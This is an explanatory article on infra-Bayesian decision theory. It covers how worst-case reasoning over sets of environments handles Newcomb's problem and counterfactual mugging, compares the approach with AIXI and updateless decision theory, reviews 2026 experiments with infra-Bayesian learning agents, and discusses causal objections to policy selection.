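Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, under which an agent makes similar choices without needing to know how the predictor works. Kosoy said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that infra-Bayesianism basically solves Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and similar paradoxes. In a later episode, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, she explained that such problems never fit inside the agent's hypothesis class, because a predictor that simulates the agent is too big for the agent to simulate.

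An infra-Bayesian hypothesis therefore describes only part of the world. Suppose an agent receives an endless string of bits and knows that every even-numbered bit comes from a fair coin, but doesn't know what produces the odd ones. A Bayesian agent still has to assign probabilities to the odd bits, and if these are wrong enough, it can also fail to learn the pattern in the even bits. An infra-Bayesian agent instead keeps the set of all probability distributions in which the even bits are fair. This is a form of Knightian uncertainty, meaning uncertainty to which the agent assigns no probabilities.

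The agent then chooses the policy with the best worst case. If $E$ is the set of environments that the hypothesis allows, *Infra-Bayesianism distillation* gives the rule as

$$\pi^*:=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{e\in E}\;\mathbb{E}[U;\pi,e]$$

The worst case provides a guarantee. If the true environment is anywhere in the set, the agent can expect at least that much utility.

*Belief functions and decision theory*, a technical post on the theory, applies this rule to problems with predictors in three steps:

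1. Write down every policy the predictor might attribute to the agent, and build one ordinary environment for each, with that prediction fixed in advance.
2. Give the agent unlimited reward if it ever acts against the fixed prediction. The post calls this outcome "Nirvana".
3. Choose the policy with the best worst case over all these environments.

For Newcomb's problem with opaque boxes and a perfect predictor, this gives two environments:

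| Agent's choice | Prediction fixed as one box | Prediction fixed as both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 1,000,000 | Unlimited | 1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | Unlimited | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The agent takes one box. It does not pursue the unlimited reward, because the worst case is always the environment in which the prediction is right. If the predictor is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the finite payoffs become 990,000 for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both, as in policy selection.

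Each environment receives an action and returns a percept, so both satisfy the chronological condition. They resemble the programs in AIXI's mixture that stop when AIXI contradicts their forecast, except that AIXI counts a contradiction as a reward of zero. The effect of a contradiction depends on how the agent combines its environments, as a calculation with the same two forecasts shows:

| How the agent combines the environments | Reward for a contradiction | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
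|---|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights (AIXI) | 0 | 500,000 | 500 |
| Average with equal weights | Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Worst case | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst case (infra-Bayesian) | Unlimited | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Best case | Unlimited penalty | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

An agent that assumes the worst compares only the outcomes in which the forecast is correct, provided that outcomes contradicting the forecast carry a very high reward. An agent that assumes the best does the same if those outcomes carry a very low reward. Unlike AIXI's choice, the infra-Bayesian choice in the table doesn't depend on weights or on where zero lies on the reward scale.

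A full infra-Bayesian agent, however, has a prior over several hypotheses and averages their worst cases. Suppose it gives weight $w$ to the Newcomb hypothesis and the rest to a hypothesis on which the opaque box's contents are completely unknown and fixed independently of its policy. The worst case under the second hypothesis is an empty box. One box is then worth $1{,}000{,}000\,w$ and both boxes are worth 1,000, so the agent takes one box only if $w$ is above 0.001. This result is inferred from the definitions, and the threshold is the same as the one for AIXI's weight on linked programs. Like AIXI, the agent needs a reason to give the link enough weight. *Belief functions and decision theory* calls its treatment of the paradoxes "cheating, in a sense", because it assumes that the agent already has the right hypothesis.

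### Remembering the other branch

In the comments on *Infra-Bayesianism distillation*, a reader asked whether the method was just evidential decision theory that rules out mistaken predictions. The author agreed that the two coincide in Newcomb's problem, but said they differ in counterfactual mugging, where the infra-Bayesian agent pays and the evidential agent doesn't.

The difference comes from how the agent updates. A Bayesian agent discards the branches that its observations rule out. An infra-Bayesian agent stores the value it would have received there as a constant, and adds that constant to everything it calculates later. For the coin toss above, the stored value is half of the prize if the fixed prediction is that the agent will pay, and zero if it is that the agent will refuse. After tails, the agent compares these totals:

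| Fixed prediction | Stored from heads | Total if it pays | Total if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will pay | 5,000 | 4,950 | Unlimited |
| It will refuse | 0 | Unlimited | 0 |

After the toss, paying still has a worst case of 4,950 dollars and refusing still has a worst case of zero. *Belief functions and decision theory* proves in general that the agent never regrets its plan after an update. Kosoy told Filan that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already published an equivalent update rule, and that the new work combined it with reinforcement learning and Newcomb-style problems.

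The post also proves that, for a single policy-dependent environment, the agent picks exactly the policies that updateless decision theory would. If the agent is unsure which of several such environments it faces, it picks the policy with the best worst case among them. The proof requires that changes to the policy in the distant future have little effect on the present. A predictor that fills today's box only if the agent will take one box in every round forever violates this condition.

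### When the decisive branch has probability zero

Building one environment per prediction can fail if the boxes are visible and the predictor is perfect. Suppose an agent's policy is to take one box if it is full and both if it is empty, but the environment's fixed prediction is that the agent always takes both. The predictor leaves the box empty, so the agent takes both boxes and collects 1,000 dollars. The prediction about what the agent would do with a full box is false, but the agent never sees a full box and so never gets the unlimited reward.

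| Policy | Fixed prediction: one box if full, both if empty | Fixed prediction: always both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box if full, both if empty | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Always both | Unlimited | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The two policies tie, although one of them really earns 1,000,000 dollars and the other 1,000. (The two other possible predictions don't lower either worst case.)

The tie disappears if the predictor sometimes errs. With a 1 per cent error rate, the environment that wrongly predicts "always both" still shows the agent a full box once in a hundred games. The agent then takes only that box, which contradicts the prediction. This gives the environment unlimited expected value, so it can't be the worst case. The agent's worst-case expected payoff rises to 990,010 dollars, compared with 11,000 for always taking both boxes.

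This works reliably only if the reward for a contradiction is unlimited. If the error rate is one in a million and the reward is only 10,000,000 dollars, the better policy has a worst case of about 1,010 dollars. An agent with this policy would accept 2,000 dollars not to play, giving up a game worth nearly a million. *Belief functions and decision theory* mentions a mathematically tidier version of the theory, in which a contradiction earns the maximum ordinary reward forever, but notes that this version can fail when the contradiction is very unlikely or far away.

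The post offers two repairs for perfect predictors. In the first, a coin occasionally makes the agent do the opposite of what it intends, and the predictor knows how the coin landed. If the predictor wrongly thinks the agent intends to take both boxes, it expects one-boxing when the coin reverses the action, so it fills the box. The agent sees the million and intends to take one box, which exposes the error. The second repair gives an impossible contradiction an infinitely small probability instead of zero, which is enough to make the worst-case rule avoid the environment. One can also skip the separate environments and list directly what each policy leads to, but then somebody has to supply the policy-dependent world that the construction was meant to replace.

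Perfect predictors cause this failure only when the agent has to give something up in a good situation to make that situation possible, because a false forecast then keeps that situation from arising. In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, the coin lands tails half the time whatever the forecast was, so the agent can always prove a false forecast wrong.

### Infra-Bayesian agents in experiments

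In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues describe what they call the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. It handles problems with a finite number of outcomes and no changing state. They tested it on Newcomb's problem and on several bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of two arms and receives a random reward.

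In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 1 dollar and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. The agent may randomize. If it takes one box with probability $p$ and the predictor has accuracy $\alpha$, the predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability $p(2\alpha-1)+(1-\alpha)$. The average reward is therefore

$$11-10\alpha+p\,(20\alpha-11),$$

which increases with $p$ exactly when $\alpha$ is above 0.55. The formula gives these rewards:

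| Predictor's accuracy | Always one box | Always both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.55 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 |

The agent's choices and rewards, averaged over 1,000 episodes, matched the optimum. It took both boxes when the predictor's accuracy was below 0.55 and one box when it was above. Aryal and colleagues report that the same approach also finds the best policy in Death in Damascus and in a coordination game.

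This is weaker evidence for infra-Bayesianism than it appears. Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the full table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy, and they state that it had nothing to learn. A worst-case rule therefore had no uncertainty to act on. The agent's model also already specified how the forecast depends on the policy, so the agent didn't need the unlimited reward for contradictions. Any program that tried a range of values for $p$ in the formula above would do equally well. Aryal and colleagues write that the agent outperforms classical decision theories, but they didn't test a causal or evidential agent on the problem, and they acknowledge that an evidential agent would also take one box when the predictor is accurate.

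The bandit experiments do test the worst-case rule, against Bayesian agents. In one of them, an arm pays 1 with a probability of either 0.3 or 0.7, and the other arm has the other probability. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying arm is a trap that occasionally costs 1,000. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent considers both kinds of world without assigning them probabilities. The table gives the median regret, which is the total expected reward that an agent lost compared with the best policy:

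| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the disaster that a badly wrong prior causes, but this caution makes it perform worse when the world is usually safe. A Bayesian agent with a good prior does at least as well as the infra-Bayesian agent in both settings.

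In another bandit problem, an unknown mechanism resets the arms' payout probabilities at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It would do so no matter how often the first arm paid more. Aryal and colleagues defend this behavior because an adversary might be making the first arm look attractive. They also note that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would choose the same arm.

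They list continuous states, large hypothesis classes and decisions over several steps as open problems. So their agent has not faced a problem where it must discover that someone is predicting it.

### The cost of searching over policies

Aryal and colleagues find the best policy by trying a finite list of candidates. This is easy when a policy is a single probability, but the number of policies grows extremely fast with the number of times the agent acts. With two actions, two possible percepts and ten cycles, a policy must specify an action for each of 1,023 situations. There are therefore $2^{1023}$ deterministic policies, a number with 308 digits.

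AIXI has the same number of policies but doesn't need to compare them one by one. In an ordinary environment, the best action after one history doesn't depend on what the agent would have done after another. The agent can therefore work backwards from the last cycle, through a tree with only $4^{10}$ complete histories, or about a million. (Weighing the programs takes separate computation, which is infinite for AIXI.) This method fails when there is a predictor. With visible boxes, what the agent would do if it saw a full box affects how likely it is to see an empty one, so it can't settle the two cases separately.

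An agent could use the shortcut for the parts of its life that no predictor examines, but only if it knew which parts those were. AIXI lacks this knowledge about the policy's influence.

### Honouring the policy once the boxes are filled

Causal theorists can accept every figure in the payoff table and still object that an agent shouldn't follow the best policy when the time comes to act. With visible boxes, the policy makes the agent leave 1,000 dollars behind even though it can already see the million. In counterfactual mugging, the agent has to pay 100 dollars when it knows it won't receive the prize.

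In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) models Newcomb's problem with a causal graph in which the agent's decision theory can influence the forecast, for example through body language or neural activity, but the agent's act can't, because the forecast comes first. He then asks which theory would earn people more on average if a policy-maker could make a whole population follow it.

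Let $x$ be the small prize, $z$ the large one, and $\Delta$ the increase in the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing when the population follows CDT instead of evidential decision theory. Following CDT gains each person $x$ and costs them $z\Delta$ on average, so CDT does better when

$$\Delta<\frac{x}{z}.$$

With the usual prizes, the limit is 0.001. A predictor that uses only people's age, sex and education can't respond to a change in their decision theory, so $\Delta$ is zero and CDT wins. If the predictor reads a program and forecasts it correctly, $\Delta$ is one. The result assumes that people have correct beliefs about the quantities their theory uses, and that the predictor is accurate enough for evidential agents to take one box.

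Sjölander also proves that CDT does at least as well as evidential decision theory whenever a theory affects people's utility only through the acts it recommends. A predictor that responds to the theory itself violates this condition, so the policy-maker's question and the agent's question can have different answers.

Supporters of policy selection reply that an agent who reasons like the causal theorist finds a full box only once in a hundred games if the predictor is 99 per cent accurate. More evidence about predictors won't settle the dispute, because both sides agree on what happens to each kind of agent.

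The dispute matters less for a program whose designer chooses its policy before the predictor reads the code, since even a causal theorist can approve of choosing the policy then. A program that only looks up its next action in a stored policy cannot reconsider later. The objection still applies to a program that computes its action when it sees the boxes. To follow the best policy, such a program has to compare policies using the beliefs it had before its first percept, ignoring what it has seen since. If those beliefs come from a mixture like AIXI's, they depend on the choice of universal machine. In counterfactual mugging, a program that began with slightly more weight on a predictor who rewards refusal than on one who rewards payment would refuse to pay. It would do so however much evidence it had since seen that its predictor rewards payment, unless its policy used that evidence.
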